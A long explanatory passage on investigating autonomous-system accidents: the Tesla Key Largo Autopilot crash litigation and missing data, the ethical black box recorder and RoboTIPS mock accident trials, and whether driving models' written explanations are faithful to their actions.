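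The families also said that the logs Tesla had failed to produce showed the car's radar detecting the Tahoe from more than 350 feet away, or nearly four seconds at 62 mph. McGee accepted that, had he been looking at the road, he would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet, or about 11 seconds.

Moore also testified, according to Electrek, that map data in the Autopilot computer marked the area as a restricted zone for Autosteer, the feature that keeps the car in its lane. Tesla's manual tells drivers to use Autosteer only on highways and limited-access roads, yet the car allowed it on Card Sound Road. If Moore read the flag correctly, the car had the information it needed to disable Autosteer there, but Tesla had not designed it to do so. The flag would then probably be the most useful item in the data for the families, because it concerns a decision by Tesla's designers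 and not how McGee drove.

The data does less to explain why the car did not brake. McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the 45 mph limit on Autopilot's cruise control for such roads. About 66 seconds before the crash, the display had warned him that the cruise control would not brake while he pressed the pedal. The two sides disagreed about whether pressing it had also disabled the automatic emergency braking.

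Tesla (2025) gives a different reason in its motion to overturn the verdict. It says that emergency braking in 2019 was designed for objects in the car's own lane, and the Tahoe was parked off the road. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, adds that a car that brakes for things outside its lane will sometimes brake unnecessarily, and the car behind may hit it. Uber had the same worry about false alarms. Moore never firmly concluded that the emergency brakes should have come on.

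The families' experts could recover the snapshot without Tesla's help and use it to establish what the software had detected. But as in Tempe, explaining what the software did next required the design rules and the reasons behind them, which had to come from the manufacturer.

Tesla also had records of the driver's habits. In three months of owning the car, McGee had collected 23 "strikeouts", which suspend Autopilot when a driver keeps ignoring its warnings. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and resumed using Autopilot. On his last trip he already had one strikeout and was one chime away from another. Tesla can cite this as proof that he was reckless, but it had recorded all of it and had not significantly restricted his use of Autopilot, much as Uber had filmed its safety driver and seldom watched the footage.

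No recorder can show whether McGee would have reached for the phone in a car without Autopilot. Mary Cummings, the families' other main expert on liability, attributed the crash to complacency and confusion about what Autopilot could do. She conceded that it would be speculative to say McGee would have left the phone alone without Autopilot.

### Tesla's account of the missing file

Tesla admitted it had held the snapshot since before the lawsuit began. It called its failure to produce the file a reasonable mistake or, at worst, a negligent oversight, made after a diligent search and in circumstances it had never faced before. The families believed somebody at Tesla had gone into the servers and tried to delete the file, and that the company had steered the police away from it. They asked the court to rule in their favor without a trial, or at least to rule that the car's design was defective.

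Judge Beth Bloom refused in April 2025 because she was not persuaded that Tesla had wilfully withheld the data or tried to destroy evidence. She found a "negligent failure" to locate the data in time and ordered Tesla to pay the costs it caused. She applied an "exceptionally high" standard of proof for bad faith, so her ruling does not establish that Tesla's account is complete or explain why searches under both identifiers missed a file that was on the servers.

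In October 2025, a Florida state judge sanctioned Tesla over documents about vehicle testing in a different fatal-crash suit, as Bolado (2025) reports in *Tesla Sanctioned For Withholding Docs In Fatal Crash Case*. Electrek's later report, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, mistakenly says that the trial judge in the Key Largo case imposed these sanctions for "willful" violations over that crash's data. The state judge did find that Tesla had acted with "deliberate disregard" of court orders, as quoted by CleanTechnica (2025). That finding is a reason to check Tesla's statements about its own records carefully, but it is not evidence of what happened to the Key Largo file.

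Even if Tesla's account is entirely true, it is hardly more comforting for an investigator, because it means that an honest search by the maker gave the wrong answer for well over a year and nobody outside the company could correct it. Until the families had the car's computers, they had little more than black-box access and whatever Tesla chose or managed to find.

Bloom also held that the delay had not damaged the families' case, since they had all the data three months before trial. That standard is fair for a lawsuit but poor for preventing the next crash, because other people kept driving with Autopilot during the delay. The families' experts had not yet seen the snapshot when Tesla recalled cars in December 2023 and made Autopilot's alerts to drivers more frequent.

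Makers have legitimate reasons to restrict access to such records. Koopman says the card inside a Tesla can hold data going back to the day of purchase, which would reveal a great deal about how the owner drives and probably where. Crash video can show bystanders who never agreed to appear in it, and detailed detection data might show competitors how the software works. These are good arguments for limiting who sees a record and what they may do with it, which courts can do, but much weaker ones for letting the maker alone determine whether a record exists. Tesla said it could not find the missing snapshot, and did not cite privacy or trade secrets as the reason it was missing.

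### The verdict and the appeal

Few of these facts would be public if the case had settled. Suits over Tesla crashes often end in dismissal or settlement, according to Fortune (2025). Poses says the families turned down "a fortune" so that a jury could hear the evidence. The trial began in July 2025 on claims that Autopilot's design was defective and that Tesla had failed to warn drivers adequately.

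On 1 August the jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*. McGee was not a defendant, because he had already settled with the families. The jury set compensatory damages at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was roughly $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone.

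These percentages do not explain the crash the way the NTSB's findings explained the one in Tempe. The families offered several theories of what was wrong with the car: that Autopilot worked on roads it was not designed for, monitored drivers badly, and failed to brake or warn. Marquette's commentary infers that the jury accepted the first two, which seems likely, but an engineer cannot tell from the verdict which change would have satisfied the jury.

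The missing snapshot also became evidence at trial, and according to Tesla's motion, three witnesses testified only about it. The families wanted to use it to justify punitive damages. Bloom ruled that it was irrelevant to those, but she let their lawyers argue in closing that it showed "consciousness of guilt" about the alleged defects. Tesla objects that what a company does with data after a crash cannot have made the car defective. The objection is strong, especially since Bloom had already declined to find that Tesla hid anything on purpose.

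Tesla has less support for its further claim that this evidence explains the size of the award. It cites a remark to the press by Cummings, who was not on the jury. Koopman and Nelson discussed the verdict within days and pointed instead to Tesla's marketing, its driver monitoring and the lack of limits on where Autopilot would run.

Tesla also argues that McGee alone caused the crash. He was speeding in the dark with his foot on the accelerator and his eyes on the floor, and Tesla says that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash. Tesla may be right about emergency braking, but this does not answer the complaint that Autopilot should not have been available on that road. The families' experts did accept, however, that switching Autopilot off would not have stopped McGee from accelerating.

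Bloom upheld the verdict in a decision made public on 20 February 2026. She wrote that the evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. On 9 July the Chamber of Commerce and three other business groups filed a brief warning that the verdict would discourage carmakers from adding safety features. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed another the same day. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) listed the appeal as pending on that date.

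The three states want the court to throw out the judgment. If it won't, they ask it to cap the punitive damages at three times Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, which would reduce them from $200 million to about $128 million.

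## The ethical black box, a recorder designed for robot accident investigators

Uber and Tesla decided what their cars would record, presumably with their own engineers in mind. Alan Winfield, a roboticist in Bristol, and Marina Jirotka, a computer scientist at Oxford, wanted robots to carry a recorder planned around an accident investigator's needs. Winfield and Jirotka (2017), in *The Case for an Ethical Black Box*, proposed that all robots and autonomous systems continuously record sensor data and "relevant internal status data", as an aircraft's flight recorder does. They called the device an ethical black box because they think it unethical to deploy a robot without one. By 2019 Winfield wanted the law to require it in all robots and some AIs, as he wrote in *Robots. What could possibly go wrong?*

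Winfield told the Guardian that without an internal log, it would be "more or less impossible to tell what happened" (quoted in Futurism's *Experts Want Robots to Have an "Ethical Black Box"*). This is about right for what went on inside the machine, but too strong for an accident as a whole. In Tempe, streaming companies supplied the best evidence about the driver, and a cleaner had to explain the damaged sensors on Rose's robot.

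### The flight recorder as a model

Larger aircraft began carrying flight data recorders in 1958. At first, the recorders stored little more than the time, navigation data, the positions of the control surfaces and how the pilots moved the controls. Modern ones record more than 1,000 values, including the autopilot's settings. A flight recorder typically keeps the last 17 to 25 hours of data, and a car's event data recorder keeps as little as 30 seconds. The ethical black box copies these recorders in time-stamping its data, storing it securely and overwriting the oldest data first.

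Jirotka points out in bidt's *Responsible robotics* that air accident investigators do not rely on the flight recorder alone, and she and Winfield don't expect robot accident investigators to rely on the ethical black box alone either.

The comparison is weaker for decisions. An early flight recorder stored how the pilot moved the controls, and investigators worked out why from interviews, training records and other evidence. A robot senses, decides and moves within one machine, and investigators can't interview it as they would a pilot. A log of only sensor readings and motor commands would leave out how the robot decided what to do.

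### Why internal state is the hard part

Internal state is what the robot's software holds in memory between sensing and acting, such as its estimate of its own position, the labels it has given to objects, and its current goal. The labels and predicted paths in Uber's log of the Tempe crash were internal state. Nobody could have told from the lidar readings alone that the software kept discarding Herzberg's earlier positions.

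How much an investigator can learn from a robot's internal state depends on the robot's design. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) considers robots with an "ethical governor", a component that checks the robot's intended actions against ethical rules. If the black box stores the governor's successive states, according to the paper, an investigator can discover "exactly why the robot made an incorrect decision". This seems right as long as the fault lies in the governor. But if a camera fault led the software to mistake a person for a coat stand, the governor's log would contain a sound decision based on false information.

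Other robots process camera images in a series of separate steps, such as finding objects and then estimating their orientation. *Open, Reproducible and Trustworthy Robot-Based Experiments with Virtual Labs* (2025) describes a tracing system for such robots that stores the results of these steps and the robot's checks on its own work, along with the raw sensor data and commands. An investigator could use such a log to find the step at which the robot mistook the person for a coat stand.

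Learned controllers are much harder to investigate this way. The internal state of a neural network that turns images into movements consists of long lists of unlabeled numbers. *Knocked Off Course* (2026) examines three networks of this type. For one of them, each recorded state contains 73 such lists, and finding out what information they carry takes further analysis, including probes. A black box could store all 73, but an investigator could not interpret them without similar analysis.

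The same research suggests a way round this. The researchers recorded every step of a run, including the image, the action and any disturbance to the robot, then replayed the recordings through frozen copies of the networks to read their internal state. A robot's recorder could likewise store the inputs and the exact version of the network, and a laboratory could regenerate the internal state later. The laboratory would need a complete set of inputs, because these networks carry over memory from earlier images. It would also need the network itself, which normally belongs to the manufacturer.

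### The draft standard of 2022

Winfield and colleagues turned the proposal into a draft open standard, numbered 0.1, and invited comments on it. They took the early standards of the Internet as their model, so anyone may read and implement it without paying a fee. The draft divides the log into three types of record:

| Record | Number | Contents | Required fields, besides size, times and checksum |
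|---|---|---|---|
| Meta data (MD) | One | Identity of the robot, its maker and operator, and the recorder | Robot's name, manufacturer, a responsible person's contact details, recorder's name and version |
| Data data (DD) | One | An index to the log | Number of robot records, place for the next one, dates and times of the oldest and newest |
| Robot data (RD) | As many as fit | Battery level, motors, touch and distance sensors, sound, camera images, text commands and replies, decisions, WiFi status | None |

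The robot data can include both the position the software commanded for each motor and the position the motor reached. Each decision has a four-digit code and, optionally, a few words giving the reason. The manufacturer or operator chooses what the codes mean, so an investigator would need a list of their meanings as well as the log.

Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot disturb the robot. Winfield and colleagues would also like robots to use the log to answer a user who asks, "Why did you just do that?", but they concede that this would break the rule that data flow only one way.

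By default, the recorder saves movements and short-range sensor readings every two seconds and camera images every ten. It saves user commands as they arrive. Once the storage is full, each new record replaces the oldest.

This sampling is meant to answer the objection that recording everything would take too much storage. The 2017 paper cited a report that Google's self-driving car gathered nearly a gigabyte of data per second, or about 86 terabytes a day. The draft's example image is 307,200 bytes. Storing one such image every ten seconds would take 2.7 gigabytes a day, or about twice that in the text format the draft prescribes. An ordinary 128-gigabyte memory card would therefore hold more than three weeks of images.

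Recording only once every two seconds loses detail. The log of the last 5.6 seconds in Tempe would have had two or three entries, too few to show the labels alternating. Overwriting is also a risk, because the draft has no rule for freezing the log after an accident. Its example index lists 400 records, which would cover only 13 minutes at the two-second rate. With a log that small, a robot that kept moving round Rose's flat would have erased the record of her fall within a quarter of an hour.

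The draft also protects poorly against tampering. Each record ends with a non-cryptographic checksum, which detects accidental damage but not deliberate changes, because anyone who alters a record can calculate a new checksum. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for AI agents, warns that without cryptographic protection "a tampered trace looks exactly like a genuine one". In the draft's own sample log, a command to run is stamped 08:40:27 but stored between entries for 08:40:38 and 08:40:40. This is surely a copying error, but in a real log an investigator would have to find out whether a faulty clock or a person had caused it.

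### Reading a log

The following fictional log extends the draft's example of a two-wheeled robot that turns left to avoid an obstacle. A man complains that a care robot ran into his foot after he told it to stop. Higher sensor readings mean that something is closer, and wheel positions are in degrees.

| Time | Decision code and reason | Right-hand distance sensor | Left wheel: demanded / actual | Right wheel: demanded / actual | Other data |
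|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:05:10.0 | 0001, go to kitchen | 5 | 1300 / 1200 | 1300 / 1200 | |
| 14:05:12.0 | 0020, obstacle detected | 23 | 1200 / 1300 | 1400 / 1300 | |
| 14:05:14.0 | 0020, obstacle detected | 61 | 1200 / 1200 | 1400 / 1330 | |
| 14:05:15.0 | | | | | Camera image |
| 14:05:15.6 | | | | | Text command: "Stop" |
| 14:05:16.0 | 0002, user command | 61 | 1200 / 1200 | 1330 / 1330 | |

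An investigator would probably begin at 14:05:12, when the robot changed course, and check the reason for the change against the sensor reading. The reading had risen from 5 to 23, so something really was close on the right. The investigator would then check the wheels. To turn left on the spot, the robot had to roll its left wheel back by 100 degrees and its right wheel forward by 100. The left wheel turned the full distance, but the right one stopped 70 degrees short while the sensor reading kept rising. A wheel pressing against a foot would produce these figures, and a failing motor might too, if the robot was drifting forward. The camera image might show which happened, if the camera was pointing low enough.

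So the robot had detected the foot and then turned, pushing its right wheel towards the foot. The log does not show why the software turned when it could have stopped. The investigator needs the design rules to find that out, as in Tempe.

The log alone can't settle the man's complaint, because its text field only holds words that the speech recogniser understood. It places his command a second and a half after the wheel had stalled, which seems to refute him, but it would look the same if he had shouted two seconds earlier and the recogniser had missed it. The microphone's recording would show who was right. Winfield and colleagues wanted robots, ideally, to keep the raw sound as well as the recognised text.

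That means a device in someone's living room stores voices and pictures, including visitors'. Winfield and colleagues include infringements of privacy among the ethical hazards they take from BS 8611. Their draft makes sound and images optional, and overwriting limits how much data accumulates, but it has no rules about who may open the log or when. Winfield (2022), in *A Draft Open Standard for an Ethical Black Box*, calls the draft incomplete and says that it covers only the data and their format. Leaving out the sound would protect the visitors, but it would also remove the only evidence that could support the man with the sore foot.

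### Choosing what to log before anything has failed

Every sensor, motor and decision field in the draft is optional. A robot could comply with records that contained only times, a size and a checksum. The draft specifies how manufacturers should record data but lets them choose which data to keep, although that choice determines what an investigator can find out years later.

Winfield faced this choice himself when he wrote a first version of the software. For his example, a small laboratory robot called the e-puck, he listed the two motors, eight infrared sensors, battery level and current decision. He left out the camera and accelerometer, noting in a code comment, reproduced in Robohub's *Back to Robot Coding part 2* (2021), that the list "will do for now". A partial list is reasonable for a demonstration, but a manufacturer with a deadline may reason the same way and never complete it.

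Winfield and colleagues expect separate standards for cars, healthcare robots and toys, since different things go wrong in each, and their draft lets manufacturers define up to 99 extra fields. Grieman (2022), in *We need to investigate when robots cause accidents*, describes a more ambitious black box that records all of a robot's inputs and corresponding actions. Nobody would have to predict failures to design it, because any cause that reached the software must have come in through an input. However, a recorder that takes only one picture every ten seconds would miss some inputs, and even a complete record would omit causes the robot never sensed, so no field in Rose's robot would have contained the word "disinfectant".

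### The mock accidents of RoboTIPS

Winfield and Jirotka's project, RoboTIPS, tested the recorder and the investigation process together by staging accidents and having people investigate them. Jirotka led the five-year, publicly funded project, which began in March 2019. The team planned three mock accidents, with a care robot, a toy robot and a driverless car, but later replaced the car with an exoskeleton.

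Rose's accident came first, in a pilot in April 2022. Five colleagues from the Bristol Robotics Laboratory played the parts, with Rose renamed Ross because all of them were men, and two researchers from Oxford investigated. The full version followed in July with five volunteers, a Pepper robot that ran through a fixed routine, and two investigators with expertise in accident investigation and robot safety. Both pairs of investigators correctly deduced the robot's part in the accident, according to RoboTIPS. Winfield did not publish the pilot's findings in detail, to avoid spoiling the full version.

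The second case, in Oxford in June 2023, concerned a girl's attachment to a robotic dog. The attachment had become addictive and stressful, partly because a software virus had changed the dog's behaviour. For ethical and practical reasons, the team staged the investigation but not the harm. Eleven people took part in the rehearsal and the event, and the investigators used testimony and the log to identify the cause of the dog's misbehaviour. This kind of harm can build up over weeks, so an investigator would want a much longer log than for a fall, even though it would record a child at play.

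### The exoskeleton trial

The third trial was the staged warehouse accident with a powered exoskeleton, which RoboTIPS ran in Bristol on 21 February 2024. Five students and an engineer played the parts. Two investigators arrived after the accident, knowing only what type of robot it involved. The lead investigator was Carl Macrae, an authority on accidents in aviation and healthcare. The volunteers had no scripted lines. Only the man in the exoskeleton knew the whole story beforehand, so that the others would see the accident for the first time as it happened.

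The suit, made by Tribonix, weighs 6.2 kilograms and helps its wearer bend the elbows under a load of up to 6 kilograms. It responds to electrical signals from the wearer's arm muscles. Its recorder logged twelve values every second and sent them by Bluetooth to a laptop. Six were muscle readings and the resulting commands to the elbow motors, and the other six were the position, torque and temperature of each elbow.

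In the story, Paul lifts boxes in the suit while Mike scans their labels and supervises him. They quarrel, and Mike falls and hurts his back. Paul carries on alone, against his manager's advice. Then a box hits him in the face, and a second supervisor finds him unconscious. The investigators inspected the scene and interviewed all six role-players before they opened the log.

| Question | Testimony | Log | Conclusion |
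|---|---|---|---|
| Did Paul push Mike? | Mike: yes, on purpose, with the suit's added strength. Paul: no, Mike was goading him. | No arm movements by the suit; muscle readings missing | Possibly not (low confidence) |
| Why did the box fall on Paul? | Paul: the suit stopped responding and kept him from shielding his face. Manager: he was upset and may have made a wrong movement. | All values drop to zero | The suit lost power (high confidence) |

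On the second question, the log contradicted the manager's account and supported Paul's. It also fitted the paramedic's evidence that he had been unable to move Paul's arm in the stiffened suit. Winfield and colleagues call the zeros "clear and unambiguous evidence" of a power loss. Yet in the same paper they recommend a "heartbeat", a regular entry meaning that the robot is on and working, because a row of zeros can also come from a fault in the recorder. That caution is justified. A motor's temperature doesn't drop to zero within a second, so the zeros cannot have been real measurements. They show that data stopped arriving, but attributing this to a power failure required the testimony of Paul and the paramedic.

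None of the twelve values measured the suit's battery or power supply, even though the team had built this recorder for the trial and knew the planned accident was a power cut. This suggests that a designer who has to guess what will fail may well not record it directly either.

The investigators also concluded, from the testimony rather than the log, that the power had failed while Paul was lifting a box. That was true in the story, but in the laboratory the organisers had disconnected the power when he was not moving a box, for safety. The elbow torque just before the zeros might have revealed the difference, but nobody seems to have noticed it.

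Even complete muscle data might not have helped much with the push. The recorder tracked only the elbows and took readings one second apart, and a man can shove somebody with his shoulder or in less than a second.

The investigators recommended that workers keep a minimum distance from anyone wearing the suit, and that a manager's instruction to stop be binding. They also recommended that the suit not freeze under load when the power fails, and that it warn the wearer if its muscle sensors fail. They based the last recommendation on the gap in the log, but the sensors may have been fine, since the suit otherwise worked normally.

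Afterwards the investigators said they had found the log hard to interpret, and asked for software that could plot the data or play it back. The team also had no exoskeleton expert. They thought they should perhaps have read the log before the interviews, since they would have asked sharper questions. But they also saw a danger in reading it first, because a log can be persuasive even when it records only part of what happened.

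### What a staged accident cannot show

RoboTIPS ran no trials in which investigators worked without the log, so its trials cannot show how much the black box improves an investigation. Two teams could have investigated the same scenario, one with the log and one without. Winfield and colleagues accept that their trials lack the strict repeatability of a scientific experiment, and reply that this is true of any experiment with real robots and real people. The reply is fair, but it does not make up for the missing comparison.

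The people involved were also close to the project. Macrae led the investigation in all three official trials, according to *New paper* (Winfield, 2024), and he had helped write the framework they were testing. The engineer who played the manufacturer's expert is an author of the paper on the trial, as is one of Tribonix's founders. An actor playing a manager could not lose that job, and Tribonix did not have to worry about being sued. The investigators in Bristol had the record the same day, whereas getting it after the Key Largo crash took years.

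The failures were also simple. Cutting the power or running a fixed routine on a Pepper robot meant that the organisers knew the cause for certain, which they needed to check the investigators' answer. Such failures do not test whether the log would help when a robot's learned controller has made a bad decision.

### After the project

Winfield promised further versions when he published the draft in 2022, but none appears to have followed. The RoboTIPS news for early 2025 consists of a conference poster about the mock investigations and a place among the finalists for a research award, with no mention of a manufacturer that fits the black box as standard. The law may persuade manufacturers more than the argument from public trust. *Valid Compliance Evidence for Fleets of Autonomous Robots* (2026) reports that European rules now attach a legal consequence to missing evidence of how a machine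 behaved, and specifies a component to produce that evidence.

The idea has developed faster in software. An AI agent receives everything it acts on as data, so recording all of it is more realistic than for a robot in a kitchen. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends logging an agent's complete inputs and outputs, including the web pages it reads and its reasoning traces (the text in which it works through a task). Developers would keep these logs for a set period, or longer if an investigation required it. *NovaFabric* addresses the problem of choosing in advance what to record by examining what actually crossed the network, not just what the agent's software logged.

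*AUDITA* (2026) presents its certified record, for systems in which several AI agents work together, as the successor to the ethical black box. The record is meant to serve both a blame-free investigation and a calculation, for courts and insurers, of who caused how much of the harm. Winfield and Jirotka also intended both uses, since in 2017 they justified their recorder partly as a means of establishing responsibility. The two uses can conflict, because a manufacturer that expects the log to be used to decide what it must pay has a reason to leave the optional fields empty.

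## Driving systems that state reasons for their actions

The draft standard for the ethical black box allows a short reason to be recorded with each decision. For a driverless car, those reasons could matter a great deal, because they may be the only account of a crash. In a thought experiment called the Molly problem, a self-driving car with nobody inside hits a young girl named Molly as she crosses a road alone, and there are no eyewitnesses. The problem is to decide what should happen next.

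The British company ADA Innovation Lab and the Technical University of Munich started the discussions that produced the Molly Problem, according to *"The Molly Problem" at a glance*, from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for communications technology. The problem is an alternative to the trolley problem, the puzzle about whom a vehicle should hit when it has to hit somebody. Bryn Balcombe, who chaired the ITU group, told Swissinfo that the aim was to focus people on which information is important. According to ITU's *Automated driving safety data protocol* (2021), the story deliberately leaves out details so that people will think about the many ways such a crash could happen.

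Balcombe (2022) reported the results of an online survey about Molly. Ninety-six per cent of respondents expected the software to be able to recall whether it had detected her, and 91 per cent whether it had detected her as a human. Seventy-three per cent would prohibit driving software without such recall. Anyone could take the survey, so the figures describe the people who chose to answer it, not the general public.

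Under the ITU report's more demanding list, the developer would have to show whether and when the car observed Molly, whether and when it classified her as a pedestrian, how it predicted her movements and how accurately, what other hazards it was tracking, and why it hit her. Uber's log of the Tempe crash covered most of this, but not why the car hit the pedestrian. Omeiza, Webb and colleagues (2021), in *Explanations in Autonomous Driving*, suggested filling that gap with explanations that include the car's observations and the road rules and traffic signs it acted on.

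### Reading the reason off the mechanism

Software can provide such an explanation if it decides by steps that a person can read and stores those steps. Suppose the car in Molly's case chooses its speed with a short decision tree. The software first tests whether any object's predicted path crosses the car's own. If none does, the car keeps its speed. If one does, the software tests whether gentle braking will stop the car in time, and brakes gently or hard depending on the result. Before the crash, the software detects Molly but predicts that she will stay on the kerb. The car therefore keeps its speed, and the log records the reason as no predicted path crossing the car's own.

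That reason is faithful by construction, because the test in the log is the one that selected the action. An investigator can also see from the tree that the car would have braked if the software had predicted that Molly would step into the road. A stored plan works similarly. If the software chooses between manoeuvres by adding up penalties for each, the stored penalties show which penalty determined the choice.

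The guarantee covers only the part of the software that works this way. Neural networks usually supply the labels and predictions that the rules take as input, so the log would show that the software predicted Molly would stay on the kerb, but not why. Another component can also overrule the decision. In Tempe, the log could have accurately recorded the planning software's reason for braking while the emergency rule kept the brakes off. To be useful, the log has to include every component that can change what the car does.

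Developers are also moving towards designs that have no readable steps. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) compares two ways of building a driving system. A modular system has separate components that perceive the surroundings, locate the car, plan its movements and control it. Engineers can trace an error to the component where it began, though the error can grow as it passes through later components. An end-to-end system is a single trained model that turns sensor readings into driving commands. It is simpler and more efficient, and developers can optimise the whole model for driving well.

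### Writing a sentence about the action

For such systems, engineers train a model to write the reason. Much of the recent research concerns Alpamayo, a family of openly released models from the chipmaker Nvidia. They are vision-language-action (VLA) models, which take in images and text and produce movements. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* describes how Alpamayo works, in outline as follows:

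1. The language part of the model receives images from several cameras, the car's recent motion and a written prompt.
2. It generates a short text, word by word, that links a driving decision to its causes, for example slowing down because the light ahead is red.
3. A second part, the "action expert", starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a path for the car.
4. While refining the path, the action expert can draw on everything the language part has computed. This includes the sentence, but also the images and the motion history.

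The sentence therefore comes before the path and can influence it, but the action expert can also compute a path from the images alone. The basic training does not prevent this. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that the language part learns to reproduce a reference text and the action expert learns to reproduce a reference path, and that each can succeed without the other.

In some other models, the text and the driving path are even less closely linked. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey, describes architectures that produce both from the same visual features, without making the path explicitly depend on the text. Developers have a practical reason to do this, since writing out the reasoning takes too long for real-time driving. Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel classify natural-language explanations as "intrinsic", meaning that they belong to the driving model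 itself, but this label overstates the connection when the path need not follow the explanation.

Such a sentence can serve as evidence only after someone has tested the model that generated it. The tests should show that changing the sentence's meaning changes the path, that changing the scene changes the sentence, and that the path matches what the sentence describes. The car must also have stored the sentence at the time of the crash, along with the exact version of the model and the raw sensor data. Otherwise nobody can repeat the tests or check whether the sentence was true.

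### Stored reasons at an intersection

An explanation's truth is separate from its faithfulness, as a hypothetical crash shows. *Towards Safe, Explainable, and Regulated Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues, 2021) describes an autonomous car and a car with a human driver at a four-way intersection without signals. Both try to turn left, mistime it, and collide. The autonomous car has stored its actions, with a justification for each and a figure for the residual risk (the danger that remained if it took the action). Investigators read these entries to find out which car made the wrong move.

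Suppose the last log entry before impact records that the autonomous car turned left because the other car was waiting, and that the risk of collision was 1 per cent. An investigator would first check that the car did turn left, and then whether the other car was waiting. If the video shows the other car standing still until the autonomous car was halfway through the turn, the justification was true, and the human driver would need to explain why they pulled out. The risk figure shows that the software had accounted for the possibility of the other car pulling out and had gone ahead anyway. The people who set the risk limit would have to answer whether 1 per cent was acceptable.

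Atakishiyev and colleagues concluded that such a log would help inspectors decide whom to blame, and so who should pay. But suppose the autonomous car's software estimated the other car's speed as zero when that car was already moving. The log entry would be the same. It would still be faithful, because the estimate of zero led the software to turn. The risk figure would be just as low, because the software calculated it from that estimate. The action, the justification and the risk figure seem to support one another, but all three depend on the same wrong estimate. An investigator who relied on them would blame the human driver, whose car stored no reasons.

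Much the same would have happened in Tempe. If Uber's software had stored a faithful reason for continuing 2.6 seconds before impact, it would have recorded that a bicycle was standing still outside the car's path, when Herzberg was in fact walking into that path.

To discover the error, an investigator needs evidence that did not pass through the faulty step, such as raw camera images, the other car's event data recorder or marks on the road. The false reason then helps engineers find which part to repair, because it shows that the rule for turning worked as intended and the speed estimate was wrong. A reason written by a language model may not help even in this way, because the car's path may not have depended on it.

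Serguei Mokhov, a computer scientist in Montreal, had earlier proposed automating this kind of cross-checking under the name of self-forensics. In the scheme of Mokhov (2009), in *The Role of Self-Forensics in Vehicle Crash Investigations and Event Reconstruction*, sensors monitor a vehicle's components and log what they find in a formal language called Forensic Lucid. Each observation has the form

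o = (P, t, min, max, w)

where P is the property observed, t an optional time stamp, min the shortest time for which it held, max the possible extra time, and w a weight for its credibility. A sensor's observations, in order, make up its account of events. Before the vehicle goes into service, engineers also write a function that describes how it passes from one state to the next. After a crash, a program applies the inverse of this function to work back from the final state to a known earlier one. It lists the sequences of events that agree with the evidence, the most credible first. An investigator can write down a theory, such as that the brakes failed before the car left its lane, and have the program check whether any sequence supports it.

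This could expose the error at the intersection if the car logged the radar and camera readings separately and they disagreed about the other car's speed, but not if it logged only the combined estimate. When several theories fit the evidence, Mokhov would usually prefer the one with more events or the one with more weight. Preferring more events is hard to defend, since each added event may not have happened. Mokhov also wanted the manufacturer or an outside certifier to ensure that the components worked as intended, so that a manufacturer could not avoid recording evidence against itself.

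The software for running Forensic Lucid was unfinished, and Mokhov left tests on large, realistic cases for later. Engineers can plausibly write down how a braking system moves from one state to the next, but they probably could not do so for a large neural network.

### What the SAX project built and tested

An Oxford project called Sense-Assess-eXplain (SAX) got as far as trying explanations on people. It belonged to a safety programme run by Lloyd's Register Foundation and the University of York. Omeiza and Kunze, in *Explainability*, describe the tree at the centre of the work, which links road rules, the car's observations and its actions. Following the tree in different ways produces different explanations of the same event. For a car that stops at a red light, they might run like this:

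| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| What | The car is stopping. |
| Why | The car is stopping because the light is red. |
| Why not | The car is not driving on, because the light is red and the rules forbid it. |
| What if | If the light were green, the car would drive on. |

The team compared the four types in a study with 101 participants, who answered quiz questions about driving events. According to Omeiza and Kunze, the "why not" group did better than the others in every category except near misses, and the type of explanation mattered most in collisions and emergencies. The "why not" group was also the only one that made more positive comments about trust afterwards than before. An investigator may well want a "why not" explanation too, since the question after the intersection crash is why the car turned instead of waiting.

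In *Providing and Assessing Intelligible Explanations in Autonomous Driving*, Omeiza (2022) then built software to generate explanations from driving data. One version used a tree-based model, trained on a new set of annotated drives called the SAX dataset, to predict the car's next action. The software turned the grounds for each prediction into a sentence. The model's accuracy on test data was 0.75, and it did best on stopping and moving.

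These explanations belong to the second design, although they come from a model that anyone can inspect, as in the first. The tree predicted what the car would do but did not drive it, so its explanations give the reasons for its predictions. One prediction in four was wrong. Even when a prediction was right, the tree might have predicted a stop because of a red light when the car was stopping for a pedestrian. The explanation would then accurately describe how the tree made its prediction but give the wrong reason for the car's stop.

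This is a smaller problem for passengers, whom Omeiza had in mind. The last study tested how safe 39 people felt in a driving simulator as the accuracy of the car's perception and the detail of the explanations varied. Omeiza noted that incident investigators could benefit too, provided the explanations were comprehensive and somebody could guarantee that they were correct and faithful, neither of which is necessary to reassure a passenger.

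### Testing whether the path follows the words

Since then, much of this research has shifted to models that both drive and write. *ORION* (2025), which presents one such model, shows simulated scenes in which the model's path followed its reasoning, and credits the model with "surprising interpretability". Scenes like these cannot show that the car would have driven differently if the reasoning had been different.

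*VLADriveBench* (2026) tested whether a model's text agreed with its actions and whether the text influenced them. ORION's text agreed well with its actions but did not affect them. The text of Alpamayo 1.5, a later version of Nvidia's model, agreed poorly with its actions but did affect them. A test of agreement alone would have ranked ORION above Alpamayo 1.5, which is the wrong order for anyone who wants to know why a car acted.

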